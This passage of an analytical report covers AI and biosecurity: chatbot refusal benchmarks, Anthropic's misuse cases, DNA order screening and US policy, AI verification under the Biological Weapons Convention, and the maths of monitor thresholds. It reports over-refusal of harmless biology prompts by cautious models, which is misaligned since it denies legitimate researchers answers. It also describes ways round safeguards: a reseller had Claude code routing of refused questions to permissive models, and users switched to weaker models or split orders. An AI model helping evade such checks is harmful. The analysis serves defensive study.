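Word lists worked better when combined with other safeguards. After the authors trained the underlying model to refuse harmful requests, the share of attacks that got past the whole system fell from 59.7% to 3.0%. They tested a small 2024 model against their own set of attacks, so commercial systems could do better or worse.

### Refusing the dangerous, answering the harmless

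Outsiders cannot easily test a company's classifier separately, but they can send requests to the finished chatbot and count the refusals. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, did this with 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts, which fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | No general user |
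| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The researchers sent every prompt to every model ten times. Unless a developer's filter blocked the reply, three small language models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. A reply with the requested content counted as an answer even if it came with warnings.

Refusal rates on the first two sets, which together contain 398 prompts, ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the most cautious models, including Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. Sonnet 4.6 failed to refuse about 14 of the 398 prompts it should have refused, and it refused about 34 of the 144 harmless ones.

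A student with ordinary biology homework would meet far fewer refusals than that. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, and the wrongful refusals were concentrated in those themes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary from the organisation behind the benchmark, calls the trade-off "real but bounded" and suggests that a clearer line between dangerous and harmless knowledge would reduce it. People who work on vaccines or biosafety often ask borderline questions, so wrongful refusals affect them most. They also need answers to many of the 149 dual-use prompts. Refusing those prompts is correct only for the general public, but a company with no separate access for verified researchers refuses the researchers too.

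Repeat tests in July suggest that more caution need not mean many more false alarms:

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

None of the four models' scores on the harmless prompts changed by more than about two percentage points. Every Gemini refusal came from the model itself in May, but nearly all came from a filter around it in July, so Google had apparently added or switched on a classifier. Because a company can change its filters without releasing a new model or telling anyone, a refusal rate applies only to the service as it was on the test date.

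An average score can hide a whole theme that a model fails to screen. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Developers may have overlooked the theme, or they may not share the view of SecureBio's experts that it is dangerous. The benchmark cannot show which explanation is right, because its answer key is itself a judgement about which prompts models should refuse.

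Each prompt was a single, direct request, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a user who spreads a project over many conversations or disguises its purpose. SecureBio plans to add attempts to trick the models and prompts in other languages. A user refused by one company's model can also try another's. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total to 388. The benchmark did not grade the quality of the answers, which may have been wrong or incomplete, and the most permissive models tend to be older or weaker. However, SecureBio estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

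### What Anthropic found among its users

Unlike the prompts in a benchmark, the real conversations a company screens are not labeled as dangerous or harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. The work in all five cases also had a plausible civilian use.

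| Work | What the classifier did | Source of the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked it | Similar work helps vaccine research, but a military institute was to carry it out |
| Plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept it off the stronger models | The results could help detect dangerous natural strains |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Let it through | The plan was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help strengthen one |
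| Catalogue of venom molecules, with software to redesign them | Let most of it through | The molecules could relieve pain or cause paralysis |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through | The stated aims were largely medical, but the user wanted the toxins described vaguely in progress reports |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It points out that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as with the thousands of people in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat who believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

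Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons capable of mass casualties, but the users in the last two cases were experts working on new molecules. The cases were therefore not classifier failures in the usual sense, and whether they count as misses depends on what the monitor is for. The biology gave Anthropic no clear reason to ban the accounts, but its rule against use from countries where it offers no service did, and it cited that rule when it banned them.

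Blocking a request did not necessarily end the work. The bird flu researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with lighter safeguards. In BioTIER, the two models refused only 28.1% and 41.1%, respectively, of the prompts they should have refused. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited, mainly clerical help with data, study design and writing. If so, the safeguards reduced the uplift even though they did not stop the project.

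The chikungunya application came through a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. A classifier that looks for dangerous biology would be unlikely to flag an ordinary programming job.

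Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate the classifier's error rate. The report gives neither the classifier's recall nor its false-alarm rate. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. That search started from who the users were, so it provides little evidence of how well a classifier would identify the same projects from their text.

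Outsiders cannot check the accounts either, since Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and most of the agents. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company has a commercial interest in such programmes, but its cases do support the point that the text of a request often does not make its purpose clear.

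### How companies screen DNA orders

A DNA supplier has two advantages over a chatbot company. It delivers a physical product to someone, and it has time to ask questions first. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how orders are screened from the perspective of a DNA company's chief executive. Software first compares the order with known sequences from pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, institution and intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA.

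The software lines up the genetic letters of the ordered sequence with those of each sequence in its database and measures how closely they match. Two stretches of 60 letters that match in 54 places, for example, are 90% identical. The software flags an order that closely matches a **sequence of concern**, a stretch linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

Many flagged DNA orders are harmless, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives and vaccine laboratories need pieces of dangerous viruses. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that typical screening produces many false positives, each needing expensive human review. The reviewer can check whether the customer works at a known laboratory with a suitable project, along with other information that the sequence does not contain. US guidance summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid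 screening* recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

Screening by similarity works less well when a dangerous sequence resembles nothing in the database. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins escaped screening software, and a fix raised detection to about 97% but left gaps, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. Developers are therefore trying to predict what a sequence does. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire, but this is the company's own claim rather than a measured result.

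How well the industry as a whole performs is uncertain. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This goal limits what anyone can publish about individual companies' results.

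### The new US rules

For most of its history, DNA screening in the United States has been voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software a few years later. Gammack calls the resulting arrangement largely an honour system, in which a company that screens bears the cost and may lose the order to one that does not.

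A 2024 federal framework put some pressure on DNA suppliers through their publicly funded customers. Its screening standard was due to change on October 13, 2026, from what a sequence resembles to what it does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised instructions had not appeared eleven days before that date. On November 5, the White House replaced the whole framework. The table compares the old and new rules, using a Rutgers University notice to researchers for the old ones and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* for the new ones.

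| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 letters, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own public statement | Screening software verified by NIST, the federal standards institute, which also tests suppliers |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Reports | From suppliers | From suppliers, and directly from screeners to authorities such as the FBI |
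| Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Violations can cost a researcher all federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

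NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and it will run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers. The mock attacks could produce the first independent, nationwide evidence on how often screening fails. However, the policy makes these duties subject to available funding, which NIST may not receive.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes specialists' mixed reactions to the US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the funds. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but warned that a buyer could still divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. He also expects the policy to greatly increase the work of institutions' biosafety staff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins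 pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back.

The largest gap is the private market, where companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money may still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone because it is simpler, but NTI notes that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Senate bill S. 3741 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies support mandatory screening in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support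 of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

American rules also have limited force abroad, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not follow them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt the rules anyway to keep access to the US market, and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

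### Combining signals from several companies

Esvelt's warning about divided orders applies beyond DNA. Someone could ask one chatbot about a virus, ask another company's model a second question, order DNA from two suppliers and buy equipment from a third. In an August 2026 report, RAND argues that such signals look ambiguous separately but can form a recognisable pattern together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the argument, which is part of a plan with nine kinds of safeguard. RAND does not expect any one of them to work against everyone. Refusals and order checks may stop a person with few resources, but a state can often get around them and has to be deterred in other ways. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the layers of defence should reinforce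 one another.

How much pooling helps depends on whether the warning signs are independent. Suppose a chatbot company and a DNA supplier each have a sign that applies to 80% of attackers and 5% of legitimate biologists. If the signs are independent, both apply to 64% of attackers but only 0.25% of the biologists, a large improvement over either sign alone. But a virologist who asks a chatbot about viruses is also likely to order viral DNA. If half the biologists who show one sign also show the other, both apply to 2.5% of biologists, ten times as many. Biologists whose work most resembles an attacker's are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. Pooling would work best with signs that honest virologists rarely show, such as a false identity or an order split for no practical reason.

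The first practical obstacle is matching chatbot accounts to DNA orders. Anthropic's cases include accounts with randomly generated email addresses and a single reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. DNA suppliers, by contrast, identify buyers by name and delivery address. Linking accounts to buyers would probably require stronger identity checks on chatbot users, most of whom have nothing to do with biology.

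Several AI companies sell business customers a service that keeps no record of their conversations, which protects trade secrets and patients' data. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic now argues that detecting misuse requires keeping at least some data, but any conversation it keeps could leak, or a government could demand it. DNA orders raise a similar problem, since a sequence may reveal an unpatented drug.

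Companies also need to know what they may legally share about a customer who has done nothing wrong. A shared warning could lead several suppliers to turn away a legitimate scientist at once, and the scientist might never learn why. RAND calls for legal clarification and a central system for sharing information, neither of which a company can provide alone. Sharing only the flags would protect privacy better than sharing conversations and sequences, but it would give investigators less evidence to judge whether a pattern is significant.

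Companies already share some information after an investigation. Anthropic sent its findings about the chikungunya platform to the affected AI companies and to governments. The November policy will go further for DNA by sending flagged orders from many suppliers to federal authorities. But suppliers will not flag orders that seem harmless to them, so the authorities will not receive the kind of weak signal that RAND most wants to combine.

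## Monitoring states under the Biological Weapons Convention

Refusals and order checks are weakest against governments, which can run their own laboratories and make their own DNA. The main legal barrier to a state programme is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. Its 189 member states promise never to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons.

The convention has no standing system for checking whether member states comply. The chemical weapons treaty has an international organisation to carry it out, while the BWC has an Implementation Support Unit with four staff. According to the unit's overview of the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a member that suspects another of a violation can consult that state under Article V and can ask the UN Security Council to investigate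 under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request.

The last major attempt to create a verification system failed in 2001. The United States refused to support a proposal that had taken years to negotiate, according to Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that the talks could have continued if the members had not needed consensus.

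Verification is also technically difficult because the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer may not be able to tell which one a laboratory is working on. Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

### The US proposal

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had been reluctant to discuss verification since 2001. He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the blog The Trench by an observer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. Neither the White House nor the State Department published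 a plan.

The US mission in Geneva briefed several member states on the idea shortly before the treaty negotiations of December 2025, as The Trench reports. US officials first gave details in public at a lunchtime event in the city on December 15. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could:

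- improve the declarations that members make about their own activities, and help them fill in the forms
- flag potentially problematic research
- help countries monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and trace its source
- improve the screening of DNA orders.

Most of these uses would help countries carry out the convention at home. Flagging research comes closest to checking whether another state is breaking the treaty, but DiNanno did not explain whose research the software would scan or who would receive the flags. He said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". At the end of his speech, he called for new thinking on verification but did not mention AI. Officials from three other departments then discussed subjects such as vaccine development and AI standards. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions from a non-governmental organisation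 about how to prepare AI for verification and show that it works.

The Trench concludes that the proposal has little substance. The blogger was sceptical from the start, but the main evidence is easy to check. There was no fact sheet, no technical description and no paper explaining the idea to the diplomats who were negotiating on verification that same month. The official record of the members' meeting, the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), lists one US paper, but without a title. The proposal had still not become prominent by the following summer. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), an account of the negotiations on August 21, 2026, does not mention it.

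### From public records to a question

The fullest description by outside analysts of how such a system might work is *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, a university journal. It starts from two problems with inspections: members hesitate to let outsiders into their laboratories, partly to protect trade secrets, and a laboratory can remove evidence quickly. Software can analyse documents remotely, without needing permission to enter a building.

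The proposed process has six steps:

1. **Collect.** Software gathers national declarations, scientific papers, patents, laws, budgets, procurement notices and public-health reports.
2. **Translate and extract.** A language model turns documents in many languages into one table, with entries such as the name of a facility and the work it does.
3. **Link.** The software matches records that concern the same facility.
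4. **Compare.** It looks for omissions, such as a laboratory that publishes papers but is missing from its country's declaration, and for abrupt changes, such as a sharp rise in purchases for work on highly infectious pathogens.
5. **Review.** A human analyst examines each flag and decides whether it is worth pursuing.
6. **Ask.** The state receives the concern, the reasons for it and time to reply in writing. If questions remain, the members can turn to Article V consultations.

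Language models are well suited to the second step. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a report from the peace research institute SIPRI (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), describes declarations arriving as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text. Few teams could read them all in every language, let alone compare them with thousands of procurement notices.

Linking records is easier to get wrong. An institute may appear under its local name in a budget, an English name in papers and an abbreviation in a procurement notice. If the software treats these as three institutes, it may report that a laboratory is missing from the declaration when the laboratory is listed under another name. If the software merges two institutes by mistake, growth at one can hide a decline at the other.

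Comparing papers with declarations would require screening to judge which papers are worrying, and nobody has yet properly measured the accuracy of this kind of screening. Each declaration also covers the previous calendar year and is due on April 15, so a project that begins in January may not appear in one for more than 15 months, even if the state reports on time.

### A laboratory that stops publishing

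A sudden fall in publications is one of the warning signs that Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests. Consider an imaginary government institute that normally publishes 12 papers a year on animal viruses and then publishes only one. If papers appeared independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing no more than one in a year would be

e^−12 × (1 + 12) ≈ 0.00008, or about 1 in 12,500.

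Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. For a laboratory that averages three papers a year, however, the chance of a year with none is e^−3, or about 5%. A system that tracked 1,000 such laboratories would find about 50 with no papers in a given year, even if nothing had changed at any of them. In practice, such gaps would be even more common, because scientists often publish several papers together at the end of a project.

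The calculation for the larger institute shows that something probably changed, but a secret weapons programme is only one possible cause. The innocent ones include:

| Innocent explanation | Where an analyst could look |
|---|---|
| The lead scientist retired or moved away with the team | The authors' addresses on newer papers |
| A grant ended | Budgets and funding records |
| The institute merged or changed its name | Government notices and the institute's website |
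| The building closed for repairs | Construction contracts |
| Staff moved to outbreak work | Public-health reports |
| The institute is waiting to file a patent | Patent records, once they become public |
| The scientists chose journals that the database does not cover | Local journals and library catalogues |
| New safety rules paused the research | Announcements from regulators and funders |
| Lawful defensive research became secret | The state's declaration, which should cover its defence programme |

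The 2026 US pause on potential gain-of-function projects could cause this pattern in laboratories that are following the rules. Many other explanations also leave public traces, so an analyst could dismiss some flags without contacting the government. Secret defensive research is the hardest case to resolve, because from outside it can look the same as work on a weapon.

A second sign would strengthen the case for asking. Suppose the institute also bought several large fermenters, the tanks used to grow microbes. It might have switched from research to making vaccines, which would explain both the purchases and the missing papers. It might also be growing microbes for a purpose the convention prohibits, and public documents may never show which explanation is right.

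The analyst's government can then ask for clarification under Article V. If the state replies that the institute now makes vaccines, other records may support the claim. If it replies that the work is confidential, the process may end there even if the concern was valid, because the convention gives nobody a routine right to visit. Asking could also damage relations with a state that has done nothing wrong.

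### The bias against open states

The declarations, officially called confidence-building measures, have been part of the treaty's work since 1987. They cover laboratories and defensive programmes, disease outbreaks, publication policies, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A declaration is public only if the state agrees, according to *CBM Report Submissions*, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's page listing them.

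The public can read declarations from only about one member state in five. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, which cites the BWC Implementation Support Unit's 2025 annual report, 113 states submitted declarations and 74 of them kept theirs restricted. The unit's September 2025 overview also gives 113 as the record number of submissions, but it does not say how many were restricted. It adds that 108 had arrived by September 12, 2025, so the 113 may refer to the previous year. The difference is too small to affect the one-in-five estimate.

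| Declaration | States | Share of the 189 members |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 39 | 21% |
| Restricted | 74 | 39% |
| None | 76 | 40% |

Papers, budgets and other records could fill part of the gap, but wealthier states tend to publish more of these too. A system that relies on public data would therefore examine open states most closely.

Suppose that every member state has 20 harmless irregularities a year, such as a missing address or an unexplained purchase. The software can detect 16 of them in each state with a public declaration but only 4 in each of the others. The 39 open states would receive 624 flags and the other 150 would receive 600. Open states would make up about a fifth of the members but receive just over half of the flags, even though all states had behaved the same way. They might reasonably decide to restrict access to their next declaration.

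Comparing each state with its own past would remove some of this bias, because a state that has always published little would not look unusual. But the software would still detect fewer of the changes in that state. Any result would need to include how much data was available, so that nobody mistakes a lack of flags for evidence of good behaviour. The support unit's electronic platform holds every declaration since 1987, and members could give the software access to the restricted ones. This would help with the 74 restricted declarations, but not with the 76 states that submitted nothing.

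A missing declaration is also poor evidence that a state is hiding something. Smith and colleagues report that, from 2020 onward, 60 members submitted a declaration every year, 76 did so in some years and 53 submitted none, including 35 that had never submitted one. They argue that states miss declarations mainly because of staff shortages, the administrative burden and a lack of continuity within governments, rather than political resistance.

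### Helping governments with their own declarations

If the main problem is paperwork, AI could be more useful to the officials who write the declarations than to analysts looking for violations. A government could use software to compare its draft with the previous year's declaration. If a laboratory was missing from the draft or a law no longer matched its description, an official could correct the mistake or add an explanation before submitting the form. The software would also help a new official see what a predecessor had reported and why.

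Smith and colleagues found in March 2026 that AI tools had not yet played any part in reporting under the convention. Elsewhere in the report they say, more cautiously, that public evidence of systematic use is limited. An official could already be using a chatbot to draft a declaration without telling anyone. AI is more common in related work; Australia's defence department, for example, has an AI tool for exporters.

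Better declarations would build confidence between honest governments, but they might not make violations easier to find. A tool that corrects mistakes in a declaration could also help a dishonest official remove the contradictions that an analyst would look for. Smith and colleagues warn that as software does more of the work, the responsible official may know less about the information behind the declaration. They recommend that a person remain clearly accountable for what the state submits.

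They consider AI verification itself "largely conceptual", partly because the data are incomplete and peaceful research often looks like prohibited research. The convention also has no institution that could evaluate an AI analysis and no agreed way for a state to challenge one. They warn that without shared standards, AI could increase disagreements between members.

### Who would control the system

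Any government can already use AI to search public records about other countries, so a shared system would be valuable mainly if states that distrust each other accepted its results. Whether they would depends on who runs it. Georgetown Security Studies Review expects some governments to resist a system controlled by the United States or a single company. They may fear that others will misread their data or use it for espionage or political attacks. Control over data and facilities is also a matter of national sovereignty.

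States are also unlikely to accept a judgement that nobody can explain. A government can't give a specific answer to a risk score of 0.83, but if it is told that an institute's output fell from 12 papers to one, with links to the papers, it can point out that seven more appeared in a local journal. Simple comparisons may therefore be more useful than a complex model, even if the model detects slightly more.

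The support unit would be the least controversial operator, but it would need more staff. If the software produced ten leads a year for each of the 189 members and each lead took half a day to check, checking all 1,890 would take 945 working days. The unit's four staff have 880 working days a year between them, assuming 220 each, and they already organise the treaty's meetings and manage the declarations.

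### Whether to use the political opening

NTI welcomed Trump's announcement and was planning a pilot project to test ways of using AI to find signs of weapons development. It did not present the technology as sufficient by itself, and also called for stronger declarations, a better-funded support unit, regular reviews of new science and an international process for assessing how well countries comply. The assessment process would be modelled on the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess how well a country is prepared for health emergencies.

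Fluegel accepts most of the technical criticism and writes that no expert expects AI alone to close the verification gap. He values the announcement for political reasons, because strong interest from a US president is rare and because Russia, which often obstructs the treaty's work, called the proposal "brilliant". He suggests that the United States supply poorer members with AI tools for medical research and preparing declarations. This would support the convention's promise of scientific cooperation and suit an administration that wants to export American AI.

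This argument holds even without a working verification system, but only if the US government stays interested. Fluegel warned on December 4, 2025, that the lack of action since the speech was already putting the opportunity at risk. The Geneva event eleven days later showed that officials had not dropped the subject, but it produced no programme for other countries to join.

A small trial could start before a larger plan is in place. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year pilot that uses declarations and other public data. Its organisers would measure whether declarations became more complete, how many questions states asked and resolved, how many states took part, and whether they found the process fair. These measures would show whether the system improves communication, but not whether it could detect a hidden weapons programme. Testing detection would require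 known cases, and the largest, the Soviet programme, dates from before most of the relevant records were online.

### Where the talks stand

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's seven topics include declarations, new science, and compliance and verification. The conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but the group did not. The annual meeting of all members in December 2025 lasted one day instead of three because the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The Trench blames Russia, and CBW Events (2025) reports that, of the dozen or so delegations that spoke, none explicitly supported the Russian position.

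The group made more progress in August 2026. By the end of that session, the support unit calculated that 93.5% of the draft report was green or yellow. Only green text is agreed, so the fully agreed share was lower. According to CBW Events, the section on declarations was fully agreed, as were almost all the sub-paragraphs on what future verification talks might cover. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as a major remaining dispute. Some states want easier access for peaceful research, while others want to keep their right to block risky transfers.

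The group's final session is due to run from December 7 to 11, 2026. The annual meeting of members is scheduled for December 14 to 16, and the next review conference must take place by the end of 2027. The group can adopt its report only by consensus, and the review conference would then decide what to do with it.

The December 2025 draft proposed another working group, open to all members, to develop compliance and verification measures that might or might not be legally binding. Even full agreement on the draft would not create a verification system. An AI pilot could become part of the group's work if the members supported it.

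Failure to reach an agreement could undo much of what the members have achieved since 2022. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that year's review conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events doubts that many states would then pay for another four years of talks. Individual delegates have already suggested working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so states could use it to investigate an alleged attack, but not to ask why a laboratory has stopped publishing.

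## False alarms, missed threats and the cost of review

A monitor that scans preprints, DNA orders or national declarations processes thousands of harmless items for every concerning one. Its usefulness therefore depends on how many harmless items reviewers must read to find a concerning one, and on how many concerning ones the monitor misses.

### Precision when threats are rare

Suppose a monitor with recall r and false-alarm rate f screens N papers, and the base rate is b. It correctly flags N × b × r concerning papers and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

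precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table uses an example on the scale of bioRxiv, with 26,357 preprints a year, half of the two-year collection that Sharma and colleagues screened. It assumes that 20 of them are truly concerning and that the monitor flags 90% of those. Both figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones. The table also assumes that a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each flag.

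| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 2,634 | 2,652 | 0.7% | 1,326 |
| 1% | 18 | 263 | 281 | 6.4% | 141 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 26 | 44 | 41% | 22 |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% makes 263 of the 281 flags wrong, because there are about 1,317 harmless papers for each concerning one. Finding all 20 concerning papers would raise the share of correct flags only from 6.4% to 7.1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%.

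The middle row is close to the earlier estimate for the bioRxiv screener, which implies about 274 flags a year. If 18 of those flags were correct, precision would be 6.6%. If the year's preprints included only five concerning papers and the screener caught them all, precision would be below 2%.

Developers need large tests to show that a false-alarm rate is this low. A monitor with a rate of 0.1% wrongly flags an average of one in 1,000 harmless items. A test on 30 safe requests, the number used to test the research prototype for screening chatbots, is too small to distinguish that monitor from one with a rate ten times higher.

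### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Let p be the probability that a particular paper is concerning, C_false the cost of flagging a harmless paper and C_miss the cost of overlooking a concerning one. Leaving the paper unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

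*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of this rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and it falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. Doctors use the same reasoning in reverse, inferring from a threshold how much worse someone considers a miss than a false alarm. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for a 5% threshold.

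Elkan points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, a review queue may be the best one available even if most of its flags are wrong, so low precision is not a fault in itself.

The rule needs a probability, however, and a rubric score of 3 out of 5 is not one. Even a model that reports probabilities can be badly wrong if concerning papers were more or less common in its training data than in the papers it screens. Suppose half of the training examples were concerning, and the model gives a new paper a 90% chance of being concerning, or odds of 9 to 1. In the bioRxiv example, where harmless papers outnumber concerning ones by 1,317 to 1, the odds fall to 9 to 1,317, a probability of about 0.7%. Elkan gives a general formula for this correction. It works only if the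 concerning papers being screened resemble the concerning training examples and the harmless papers resemble the harmless ones.

The cost of a miss is much harder to pin down. Assume that checking a harmless paper costs $50 and that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The threshold then depends on the chance that overlooking a concerning paper leads to a pandemic:

| Chance that a missed paper leads to a pandemic | Expected cost of a miss | Threshold for flagging |
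|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 billion | $1,000 | 4.8% |

In the first row, reviewers should read every paper, because even those the example monitor left unflagged have an average 0.008% chance of being concerning (2 in 26,076), well above the threshold. In the last row, they should ignore any paper with less than about a 5% chance. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these rows.

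Estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents vary just as widely, even though accidents leave records. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis written for the NIH, describes a dispute between the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby, and the virologist Ron Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a high-containment laboratory operates, with 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths if one occurred. They expected between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, although multiplying their two lowest figures gives only 200. Fouchier estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. He started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own bird flu research.

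*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* shows how such a range can carry over from one estimate to the next. It starts from a commissioned risk assessment that put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of US research at 0.002% to 0.1%. It doubles that range to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four, assuming a quarter of the research is done in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide, and the highest figure is still 50 times the lowest.

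Setting a threshold for screening papers requires an estimate of how much risk one overlooked paper adds, which is more specific than any of these figures. Even good data on that risk would not entirely settle where to set the threshold. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that people can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about how much weight to give a very small chance of catastrophe.

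### When reviewers' time sets the threshold

Most organisations will probably avoid this problem by basing the threshold on the staff time they have. A team with 100 hours a year for first reviews can check 200 flags at half an hour each. It can rank the papers by score and read the top 200, which makes the 200th paper's score the threshold. For this to work, the monitor only has to put papers in roughly the right order.

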